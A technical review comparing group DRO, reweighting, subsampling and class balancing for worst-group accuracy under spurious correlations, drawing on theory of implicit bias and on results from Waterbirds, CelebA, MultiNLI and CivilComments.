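*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) describes a family of algorithms that search for the group weights explicitly. The algorithms start with equally sized training sets for the groups. Each round, they train on the current mix, measure each group's loss and raise the weight of the groups with high loss. The crudest version does this by adding another copy of the worst group's examples to the training data each round.

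In the two-group example, suppose every round trains to the minimum. The search starts with one copy of each group, which gives $t = 0.667$ and leaves the first group with the higher loss. A second copy of the first group raises its share to 0.667, which overshoots. Now $t$ falls to 0.5 and the second group has the higher loss, so the next copy comes from that group. The first group's share continues as 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571, 0.625 and 0.556, with shrinking swings around 0.586. The exponential weight updates of group DRO perform a smoother version of this search, taking a gradient step each time instead of training to the minimum.

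### What remains true for neural networks

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no group weights that lead to the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to one of two other parameter values, each with a worst loss of 1.0.

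Słowik and Bottou prove a weaker result that covers non-convex losses. Suppose there are finitely many groups, $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the group DRO objective, and each group's loss is differentiable there. Then some fixed weighted average of the group losses has zero gradient at $\theta^*$. Otherwise, some direction would lower every group's loss at once, and $\theta^*$ could not be a local minimum. They also extend the result to infinite families of distributions under further conditions, but comparisons with a fixed list of groups don't need the extension.

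A zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with the losses $\tanh(1+w) + \epsilon w^2$ and $\tanh(1-w) + \epsilon w^2$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. (A figure caption in the main text prints the first function twice, but the appendix has the correct pair.) The larger of the two losses is smallest at $w = 0$, where both are 0.762. With equal weights, the weighted loss has a zero gradient at $w = 0$, but that point is a local maximum. Gradient descent would move away from it and end with one group's loss at about 1. Other weights don't help, because both losses curve downwards at $w = 0$ and so does every weighted average of them.

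Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens much in large networks. They cite measurements in which the loss surface along the path of training was almost flat, except in a few directions where it curved upwards. They also argue that a DRO algorithm that works by descending a weighted loss could not find such a solution. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm differs little from minimizing the average loss on a well-chosen mix. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it by training deep networks with both methods. It also applies to minima, and the best MultiNLI models of Idrissi and colleagues may not have been near one, since their training stopped after about two epochs with RWG and five with group DRO. The equivalence also does not determine which model training will find when a network can fit every example, since fixed weights then lose much of their effect.

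### Equal weights as a choice of tolerances

There is also a converse, which shows what balancing does in terms of group DRO. Słowik and Bottou subtract a calibration constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \{L_g(\theta) - r_g\}$$

They prove that a local minimum of the weighted loss, for any fixed weights, is also a local minimum of this problem if each $r_g$ is set to group $g$'s loss at that point. Otherwise, some small step would lower every group's loss, and therefore the weighted loss.

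In the two-group example, equal weights give losses of 0.444 on the first group and 0.222 on the second. Group DRO gives the same solution when these two numbers are the calibration constants. Balancing the groups in this example is thus equivalent to running group DRO while tolerating a loss 0.222 higher on the first group than on the second. RWG always involves such tolerances, but its user does not choose them and usually does not know them.

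The group-size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues is another choice of constants, $r_g = -C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Słowik and Bottou suggest setting each constant to the lowest loss the model could reach if trained for that group alone. This is meant for groups that are hard for reasons no weighting can fix, such as photographs from a bad camera. With equal constants, such a group would dominate the objective, and the model would lose a lot of accuracy on the other groups for a small gain on this one. Even in their illustration, a linear classifier with two groups, DRO raised accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82% and lowered it on the majority from 97% to 83%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the application, and Słowik and Bottou favour explicit constants partly because they make the decision visible.

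### The first test of equal weights

The RWG results above come from a search in which Sagawa and colleagues tested equal weights. They call the method upweighting, and they applied the weights through sampling because an earlier study had found this more effective than similar schemes. The next table gives their worst-group accuracies with standard errors. The last column combines the two standard errors as if they were independent.

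| Benchmark | RWG | Group DRO | Lead of group DRO | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| CelebA | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| MultiNLI | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 | 12.9 | 2.1 |

The leads on the two image datasets are at most twice their standard errors, which reflect the limited number of test examples but not the variation between training runs. On MultiNLI, the lead is six times its standard error. RWG had no advantage in average accuracy there either, with 81.2% compared with 81.4% for group DRO and 82.8% for ERM.

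Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group on MultiNLI, so the network fitted it extremely well but fitted the others worse. (They write that the group's training accuracy was "extremely low", which only makes sense if they meant its training loss.) In the two-group example, equal weights also favour the group whose loss is easier to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues do not report each group's training loss, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

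### Why MultiNLI is the exception

In the wider search by Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO again led on MultiNLI, scoring 78.0%, 8.4 points above RWG. The gap held across the five best settings for each method, where the lowest score for group DRO was 76.4% and the highest for RWG was 69.8%.

In their explanation, the spurious correlation is mild because only a small share of sentence pairs contains a negation word. Balancing the groups removes the correlation entirely, which they consider too strong a measure for a mild problem because it severely limits what the network can learn. SUBG throws most of the data away, and they argue that RWG has a similar effect when training stops after a few epochs, because the network has then seen only part of the large groups. Group DRO can adjust the weight on each group and so avoids this limit.

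The direct evidence for this account is a single sentence pair, which Idrissi and colleagues label as cherry-picked. In the first sentence, the narrator remembers that Mrs Cavendish had brought Cynthia her coffee, and in the second, he forgets that Cynthia had prepared it. The group DRO model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction and was sensitive to the word "remembering", while the RWG and SUBG models misclassified it. The pair illustrates the idea that balancing deprives the network of useful features, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

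Their own results count against the lost-data part of the explanation. The best RWG model trained for about two epochs, or about 412,000 random draws, enough to include about 64% of the largest group at least once and about 141,000 different sentence pairs overall. SUBG used 9,126 pairs, about one-fifteenth as many, yet the two methods scored within a point of each other. If the loss of data were the main problem, RWG should have done much better than SUBG.

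The claim that equal shares are too severe has better support, from the experiment in which Hill and colleagues varied the group sizes. Equal shares change this dataset drastically, raising the share of pairs with a negation word from 7% to 50% and that of the smallest group, entailment with negation, from 0.7% to 17%. In two epochs, RWG draws each of that group's 1,521 pairs about 45 times.

A smaller change would also remove the correlation. One could leave negation words in 7% of the pairs and equalize the three classes separately among those pairs and among the rest. Each group with negation would then hold about 2.4% of the data and each group without it about 31%. Negation would no longer help predict the label, but the groups would still be far from equal in size. Idrissi and colleagues did not train on such a mix, so we can't tell from their results how much harm came from removing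 the correlation and how much from overrepresenting negation words.

The correlation is even weaker in CivilComments, yet RWG and SUBG did slightly better than group DRO there, so a weak correlation alone does not make balancing fail. The share of data with the spurious attribute may matter more, since 40% of the comments in CivilComments mention an identity. MultiNLI is also the only one of the four benchmarks whose classes are already equal in size, so balancing its groups cannot help by correcting class sizes. Four datasets are too few to tell which difference is responsible.

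A more direct test would be to record the weights that group DRO settles on for MultiNLI, then train a new model with those weights fixed. If the new model came close to 78%, finding the right weights would explain the exception. If it stayed near 70%, how the weights change during training would have to matter. Neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues report this experiment.

### Learning a weight for every example

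*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* extends the search by learning a separate weight for each example. Its method, GSR, works only on a network's last layer, which keeps the computation manageable.

1. Set aside 10% of the training data and train the network with ERM on the rest.
2. Freeze all layers except the last, and fit a new last layer to the data set aside. Every example has the same weight at first.
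3. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss of each group in a target set, which is half of the usual validation set and has group labels.
4. Change the weights to lower these losses, with most emphasis on the groups that do badly, and fit the last layer again.

The estimate in step 3 is an influence function. For example $i$ and group $g$ it is

$$-\nabla L_g^{\text{target}}(\psi)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\psi)$$

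where $\psi$ stands for the parameters of the last layer and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that raising the weight of example $i$ would lower the loss of group $g$. An $\ell_2$ penalty makes the last layer's loss strictly convex, so that $H$ has an inverse and the formula gives the exact rate of change. GSR also differs from group DRO in the losses that guide it. Group DRO moves weight towards groups with a high training loss, while GSR judges the weights by losses on examples that the last layer was not fitted to.

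GSR reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% on MultiNLI, slightly above the published scores for group DRO. In the same paper, last-layer retraining on equal groups scored 74.7%, 3.8 points below GSR. GSR also led that method by 1.6 points on CivilComments, tied with it on Waterbirds, and trailed it by 1.3 points on CelebA. Learned weights therefore helped most on the dataset where equal weights do worst, as one would expect if equal shares were the problem. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group balance, because GSR also varies the weights within groups and the two methods fit the last layer to different data. A version of GSR without the matrix $H$ reached only 74.7% on MultiNLI, so the gain also depends on how accurately the method computes its updates.

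Hill and colleagues cite this paper for the point that equal group shares may not give the highest worst-group accuracy, though they add that equal shares often come close. The paper supports this. On all four benchmarks, the minority groups' total weight rose during the search and the majority groups' total weight generally fell, but the best models did not end with equal totals.

The stronger claim that the best MultiNLI mix still contains more majority-group than minority-group data does not follow from that description, because the discussion of the weights does not specify which MultiNLI groups ended with the larger totals. The claim is plausible, though. Every example starts with the same weight, so the groups without negation begin with about 93% of the total and would still have the larger share if the search stopped well before equality. The experiment by Hill and colleagues also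 supports the claim, and it is stronger evidence than the GSR weights because it varied group sizes directly.

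## Why discarding data and reweighting it give different models

SUBG and RWG both give every group an equal share of the training data, but they can produce very different models when the network can fit every training example. This is because discarding an example changes which perfect fits are possible, while reweighting it does not. The clearest case is logistic regression, where the result of long training is known exactly.

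### Logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression is a linear classifier. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$ and has the loss $\log(1 + \exp(-y\,\theta\cdot x))$. The quantity $y\,\theta\cdot x$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The data are linearly separable if some $\theta$ gives every example a positive margin. In that case the loss has no minimum, since doubling such a $\theta$ doubles every margin and lowers every loss. Training makes $\theta$ grow without limit, and only its direction affects the predictions.

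Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent turns $\theta$ towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

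This happens because the loss is close to $\exp(-\text{margin})$ for large margins, so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 20. As $\theta$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, come to determine the direction of $\theta$.

Multiplying an example's loss by a weight $c$ is equivalent to lowering its margin by $\log c$, because $c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}$. The largest ratio of RWG weights on Waterbirds is 62.5, which corresponds to a margin difference of 4.1. This difference matters when margins are around 5 but not when they are around 500, so all positive weights eventually lead to the same classifier. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the effect remains however large the margins grow.

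Suppose the negative examples are at $-2$ and $-1$ on a line and the positive examples are at 2 and 3. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0.5, midway between $-1$ and 2. If the example at 2 has a weight of 100, the classifier $wx + b$ initially puts the boundary further left, by about $\log(100)/(2w)$. This shift falls from 0.46 at $w = 5$ to 0.23 at $w = 10$ and goes to zero as $w$ grows. Discarding the example at $-1$ instead moves the boundary to 0, and it stays there.

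However, the weights lose their effect very slowly. The slope $w$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the shift requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that bounded positive weights change neither the limit nor the $1/\log t$ rate of convergence after $t$ steps. The weights affect only a constant in the bound on the remaining distance. The paper also found that the weights do change the final solution when the data are not separable, as is usual for a small model.

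Group DRO changes its weights during training, but that does not necessarily help. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) shows that a broad class of reweighting methods, including variants of distributionally robust optimization, does not improve over empirical risk minimization (ERM) for overparameterized linear models and very wide networks. In the same analysis, regularization helps only if it is strong enough to lower average training performance significantly.

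These theorems do not cover the networks in the benchmark experiments. Xu and colleagues build on results for non-linear networks that require, among other things, that the network have no bias terms. Soudry and colleagues also warn that other optimizers, such as Adam, are biased toward different solutions, and Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a variant of Adam.

### Fading weights in deep networks

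Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same behaviour in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1 and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

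The networks' predictions for individual images also converged. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in random initialization. The comparison slightly favours the weighted models, because each of their predictions was a majority vote over nine networks. It still suggests that the weights mattered no more than chance differences between runs.

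BERT behaved similarly when trained to recognize paraphrases, but the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Discarding part of one class did change the predictions, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated experiments of this kind, with generally consistent results.

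Some training choices restored part of the weights' effect. An $\ell_2$ penalty did so, probably because it keeps the parameters from growing until the support vectors dominate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the effect. In a residual network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but it vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers. They could not explain why this happened.

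ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, so this may help explain group DRO's 17-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds in the original experiments, where both networks fitted every image. The 300 epochs of training may also have been too few for the weights to lose their effect. Neither explanation accounts for the tie on CelebA in the same experiments.

### Memorizing the minority

Even if long training removes the effect of group weights, that does not explain why the resulting model does badly on minority groups. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of models trained with group weights on the loss. For CelebA, the study used ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, it used logistic regression on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network.

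Larger models had better average accuracy but worse worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group and reached a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. Wide networks fitted every training example, but their worst-group test accuracy was below 40%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features reached 73.4%, while the best model with zero training error reached 57.6%.

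Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features. When $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles. The model can therefore memorize an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the parameters, which changes the prediction on that example and hardly any other. Each memorized example adds to the squared norm $\|\theta\|^2$.

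A classifier that fits all the training data can do so in two ways:

- It can use the spurious feature for the majority groups and memorize the minority groups. Its squared norm then needs to be no more than a constant plus an amount proportional to $n_{\min}$, the total number of minority examples.
- It can use the core feature for all groups and memorize every example whose core feature is misleading. If the core feature is noisy, its squared norm is at least proportional to $n$, the total number of examples.

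The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all classifiers that fit the data with margins of at least 1, so it favours the spurious feature when $n_{\min}$ is much smaller than $n$. At test time, the memorized noise does not help classify new minority examples, and the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

The theorem assumes a far stronger imbalance than the benchmarks have, with at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example. It also assumes at least 100 minority examples, a noisy core feature and a nearly noiseless spurious feature. Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. A reweighted model without noise features has an error below one quarter in a comparable setting with unlimited data. Simulations showed the same pattern under milder conditions, with 3,000 examples,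 90% of them from majority groups. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 45%. When the groups were equal in size, large models beat all the small ones.

On Waterbirds, a classifier that relied on the background would have to memorize the 240 minority examples among the 4,795 training images, or 5%. One that relied on the bird would have to memorize every image whose bird features mislead it. If all images are equally hard to memorize, relying on the background requires less memorization whenever the bird features mislead on more than 5% of images. Reweighting doesn't change these counts, but subsampling does. SUBG keeps only 224 images, half of them minority examples, so relying on the background then requires less memorization only if the bird features mislead on more than 50%.

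The experimental results are consistent with this account. Large networks trained on subsampled CelebA data reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, more than 10 points above the best small network trained with group weights, at about the same average accuracy. A strong $\ell_2$ penalty helped large reweighted models considerably but made little difference to subsampled ones.

### An example with 1,200 noise features

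Idrissi and colleagues adapted the linear model to compare ERM, SUBG and RWG. The core attribute always equals the label, while the spurious attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in training, so it matches the label in 90% of examples. The core feature is centred at $\pm 1$ with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature is centred at $\pm 4$ with a standard deviation of 0.6. There are also 1,200 noise features, more than the number of training examples.

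Unlike in the model above, where the core feature was noisy, the core feature here gives the wrong sign only about once in $10^{11}$ examples, so a classifier could fit all the data with it and memorize nothing. Training still favors the spurious feature because its scale is larger. It needs only a quarter of the weight to produce the same margin, and gradient descent learns it faster.

The difference already appears in the first training step. If the weights start at zero, this step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times that feature.

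| Training data | Average of $y$ times the core feature | Average of $y$ times the spurious feature | Relative contribution to the prediction (core, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data (ERM) | 1 | 3.2 | 1, 12.8 |
| Equal groups (SUBG or RWG) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |

The last column multiplies each weight by the typical size of its feature. After one ERM step, this product is nearly 13 times as large for the spurious feature as for the core feature, and the model misclassifies typical minority examples. With equal groups, the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label, and the core feature has the larger product.

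In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, with results averaged over eight random seeds, ERM used the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and the noise features to memorize the minority examples. SUBG relied on the core feature and had good worst-group accuracy. RWG also did well, but its worst-group accuracy fell with further training, so it needed careful early stopping.

The decline of RWG fits the analysis of separable data. Once the model has memorized a minority example through the noise features, that example's loss is close to zero, so it adds little to the gradient even with a large weight. The majority examples, which favour the spurious feature, then have more influence. SUBG leaves no more majority examples than minority ones, so this imbalance does not develop.

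### The reach of a large sample

A larger group can also move the boundary without memorization. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen even with a single feature. The maximum-margin boundary on a line lies midway between the closest examples of the two classes, and the most extreme example in a large random sample tends to lie further out than the most extreme example in a small one.

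Suppose one class has 10,000 examples centred at $-5$ and another has 100 centred at 5, both Gaussian with standard deviation 1. On average, the large class's closest example to the other class is 3.85 from its mean, at about $-1.15$, and the small class's is 2.51 from its mean, at about 2.49. The boundary halfway between them is at 0.67, nearer the small class. Subsampling the large class to 100 examples moves the expected boundary to 0, which minimises the higher of the two classes' error rates. The small class's error falls from about 7 in a million to 0.3 in a million.

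Their theorem for Gaussians covers a large class of $p$ examples and a small one of $\beta p$, where $p$ must be sufficiently large and $\beta$ at least $p^{-3/4}$. The class centres must also be far enough apart for the training data to be separable. For constants $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the boundary positions $b$ satisfy, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon - 2\delta - 3\gamma$,

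$$|b_{\text{ERM}}| \ge \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\log(1/\beta) - 2\log(1/\gamma)}{2\sqrt{2\log(\beta p)}}, \qquad |b_{\text{sub}}| \le \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2\sqrt{2\log(\beta p)}}$$

As the imbalance grows, the ERM boundary moves farther from zero, the ideal position, relative to the subsampled boundary. If also $p\beta^2 \ge \epsilon$, the worst-class error is at most $2\epsilon/(\gamma p)$ with subsampling and at least $\epsilon\gamma^{1/4}/(2p\beta^{1/12})$ with ERM. These bounds are very loose. For the probability above to be positive, $\gamma$ must be below one third, and the ERM bound then exceeds the subsampling bound only if $\beta$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. The theorem therefore shows that subsampling gives lower worst-class error under extreme imbalance, but it does not guarantee a gain at realistic sizes.

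The effect disappears for a uniform distribution. Its draws are bounded, and the extremes of both a large and a moderately large sample fall close to the endpoint, so the ERM boundary is already near zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that in this case, however large the samples, there is at least about a 1/16 chance that ERM does as well as subsampling or better, so subsampling cannot be guaranteed to win almost always.

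Chaudhuri and colleagues extend the argument to groups, where imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Within each class, the majority and minority groups have the same round shape, with centres a distance $2\|\psi\|$ apart along the spurious feature. Let $X(n)$ be the typical distance from the centre to the furthest of $n$ draws in any direction. ERM converges to the classifier it would find without any minority data if, apart from small terms,

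$$X(p) - X(m) \ge 2\|\psi\|$$

where $p$ and $m$ are the sizes of each majority and each minority group. Under this condition, the majority group extends so far that it surrounds the minority group of the same class. The minority examples are then not support vectors and have no influence on the boundary. If $X(p) - X(m)$ instead becomes negligible compared with $2\|\psi\|$, as it does for uniform distributions, ERM converges to the classifier that uses only the core feature.

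The condition probably fails on Waterbirds. With Gaussian groups of 3,498 and 56, the left side is about 1.3 standard deviations. If the spurious feature's centres were that close together, it would identify the background only about 74% of the time, and a pretrained network surely does better. The theory also implies that a clearly separated spurious feature is harmless, but in simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, more informative spurious features did more harm. This conflict probably comes from the simulations' noise features, which let the model memorize the minority.

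Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their account on features from a fine-tuned ResNet-50, reduced to the four directions that explain about 99% of the variance. Fitting a linear classifier to a balanced subsample instead of all the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, so the gain does not require thousands of features. But four features probably can't separate the classes in 162,770 CelebA photographs, and reweighting should also work when the data aren't separable. The experiment can't show that the tails of the distribution caused the gain without a reweighted classifier for comparison.

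### Removing the regularization

Both theories imply that SUBG should need less regularization than RWG or group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by repeating their model selection with only weakly regularized models, which used a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Method | All models | Weakly regularized models | Loss |
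|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 66.4 | 12.0 |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 10.3 |

SUBG kept nearly all of its accuracy, and its lead over RWG grew from 0.4 points to 10.9. Subsampling that equalized only the classes lost 8.5 points, so a smaller dataset alone does not explain SUBG's result. Equalizing only the classes leaves the minority groups small within their classes, so the spurious feature still helps predict the class.

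The results for the other methods are less clear. ERM lost 9.4 points even though it has no group weights, so most of the loss for RWG and group DRO may have other causes. RWG's lead over ERM shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3, as one would expect if its weights had lost much of their effect. Group DRO's lead fell only from 7.0 points to 6.1, although the theory of separable data predicts that it will disappear. Training may have been too short for that, since the text models trained for only seven epochs and Byrd and Lipton's BERT models needed more than 100.

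Differences in the number of training steps also complicate the comparison with SUBG. All methods trained for the same number of epochs, but an epoch of SUBG is 5 to 29 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. SUBG therefore processed far fewer examples even without early stopping, which may have protected it from some of the decline. The Waterbirds training curves suggest that this doesn't fully explain SUBG's stability, because SUBG remained stable through 360 epochs, or about 81,000 images, while the best RWG model came after about 14,000 images.

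### Early stopping and subsampling

RWG works best when training stops early, and Idrissi and colleagues point out that it then resembles subsampling. Because RWG draws with replacement, a short run misses some of the majority examples. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right) \approx N\left(1 - e^{-k/N}\right)$$

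They state that the best RWG model on CelebA stops after three epochs, having seen only 44% of the majority examples. The formula gives 44% after about one epoch, because half of the 162,770 draws in an epoch go to the 138,503 people who are not blond, which makes $k/N$ 0.59. After three epochs, $k/N$ is 1.76 and the share seen is 83%. In their list of best settings, the model that stops after three epochs is the Waterbirds one, and the CelebA model stops after 6.2 epochs, by which time it would have seen 97%.

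The next table applies the formula to the largest group of each benchmark, using the stopping times of the best RWG models.

| Benchmark | Epochs of RWG | Share of the largest group seen by RWG | Share kept by SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.0 | 64% | 1.6% |
| CelebA | 6.2 | 97% | 1.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2.0 | 64% | 2.3% |
| CivilComments | 3.0 | 74% | 8.6% |

Early-stopped RWG therefore sees most of the majority data, so the number of different examples doesn't explain well why it resembles SUBG. The gradients explain it better. At any given parameters, the two methods have the same gradient on average over the random draws, because both give each group equal weight. They therefore push the model in the same direction at first, as in the example with 1,200 noise features. They diverge once the model starts to fit individual examples, because RWG repeats the few minority examples far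 more often than the majority ones, and the minority losses vanish sooner. Early stopping ends training before this difference has had much effect.

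## Balancing classes when group labels are missing

SUBG, RWG and group DRO all need a group label for every training example. These labels can be expensive to collect, and sometimes nobody knows what the spurious attribute is. Class labels are always available, so a cheaper option is to balance the classes and hope that this also makes the groups more balanced.

### Three ways to balance classes

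The first two methods below are the class versions of SUBG and RWG, and their names come from Idrissi and colleagues.

- SUBY discards examples at random until every class is the same size as the smallest.
- RWY keeps all the data and samples each batch so that the classes have equal shares on average.
- Class upweighting samples batches in the ordinary way but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by $\gamma$, the ratio of the larger class size to the smaller.

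RWY and class upweighting pursue the same objective. With two classes of sizes $n_1 > n_2$ and average losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, the upweighted loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(n_1 L_1 + \gamma\, n_2 L_2\right) = \frac{n_1}{n}\,(L_1 + L_2), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

RWY minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(L_1 + L_2)$, which differs only by a constant factor (1.7 on CelebA). SUBY has the same objective on average over its random selections, but it trains on fewer distinct examples.

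### What class balancing does to the groups

Suppose there are $K$ classes, and group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n_c$ examples in its class. After class balancing, the group's share of the data is

$$\frac{n_g}{K\, n_c}$$

Class balancing does not change each group's share of its own class, $n_g/n_c$, so it reduces inequality between groups only to the extent that the inequality comes from the class sizes. The next table applies the formula to the training counts, with the values before and after class balancing in the last two columns.

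| Benchmark | Largest class ÷ smallest | Examples kept by SUBY | Share of the smallest group | Largest group ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3 | 2,226 of 4,795 | 1.2% → 2.5% | 62.5 → 19.0 |
| CelebA | 5.7 | 48,534 of 162,770 | 0.9% → 2.9% | 51.6 → 16.5 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 205,866 of 206,175 | 0.7% → 0.7% | 44.3 → 44.3 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 7.8 | 61,030 of 269,038 | 4.7% → 18.9% | 11.6 → 1.6 |

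On CivilComments, class balancing comes close to group balancing. On MultiNLI it changes nothing, because the three classes are already equal in size. CelebA is in between, as class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the data, but men still make up 5.7% of the blond class and 48% of the non-blond class, so gender remains a useful predictor of hair colour.

Class balancing can still help a classifier recognize blond men, because it makes being male count less strongly against being blond. In the CelebA training data, men who are not blond outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, so a classifier that estimates probabilities needs strong evidence from the hair to label a man blond. Balancing the classes reduces this ratio to 8.4 to 1, and balancing the groups would make it even.

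On Waterbirds, class balancing helps one minority group and hurts the other. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land, and balancing reduces this to 19 to 1, which helps the waterbirds on land. But waterbirds already outnumber landbirds by 5.7 to 1 on water, and balancing raises this to 19 to 1, which hurts the landbirds on water. The two minority groups together make up 5% of the data before and after balancing.

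### Results without group labels in training

The experiment by Idrissi and colleagues included SUBY, RWY and a more elaborate method, Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice trains one network with ERM for a few epochs, then trains a second on data in which the training examples misclassified by the first appear several times, on the assumption that many of them belong to minority groups.

None of these methods uses group labels in training, but Idrissi and colleagues again chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

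| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWY | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| SUBY | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |

RWY gains most over ERM on the datasets where class balancing changes the groups most. The gain is 6.2 points on CivilComments and 3.2 on CelebA, compared with 0.6 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MultiNLI. On average, RWY closes a little over half of the gap between ERM and RWG (78.4%). It beats Just Train Twice by 2.1 points and takes about half as long per epoch. Just Train Twice has two more settings to tune, the length of the first training run and the number of copies, so the same 50 random combinations cover its options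 less thoroughly.

On MultiNLI, SUBY removes only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs, so it is practically the same procedure as ERM. Yet it scored 2.7 points lower, more than three times the standard error calculated from the five runs. Most of that gap must come from luck, probably in the random choice of settings. Other differences of two or three points in this experiment, including RWY's lead on CelebA, could therefore also be luck, though the gain on CivilComments is harder to explain that way.

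RWY looks better when there are no group labels at all. When models were selected by average validation accuracy, it averaged 63.1%, compared with 57.9% for ERM, 54.4% for Just Train Twice and 45.2% for SUBY. It also beat RWG, which used group labels in training and averaged 61.2% under the same selection rule.

### When discarding data does harm

Judging by the group counts, SUBY's random selection is unlikely to miss the worst group altogether. Idrissi and colleagues advise against SUBY and suggest that this could easily happen because the group is so small. On Waterbirds, SUBY cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, give or take six. On CelebA and CivilComments, the worst groups under ERM belong to the smaller class, from which SUBY removes nothing.

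LaBonte and colleagues give a more precise rule, which is that SUBY does harm when the larger class contains a small minority group, because it discards most of that group. This is the case on Waterbirds, where SUBY lowered worst-group accuracy in their experiments. On CelebA, the larger class consists of about 72,000 women and 67,000 men, so SUBY can cut both without making either rare, and it keeps all 1,387 blond men because they are in the smaller class. In their CelebA experiments, SUBY was the best of the class-balancing methods.

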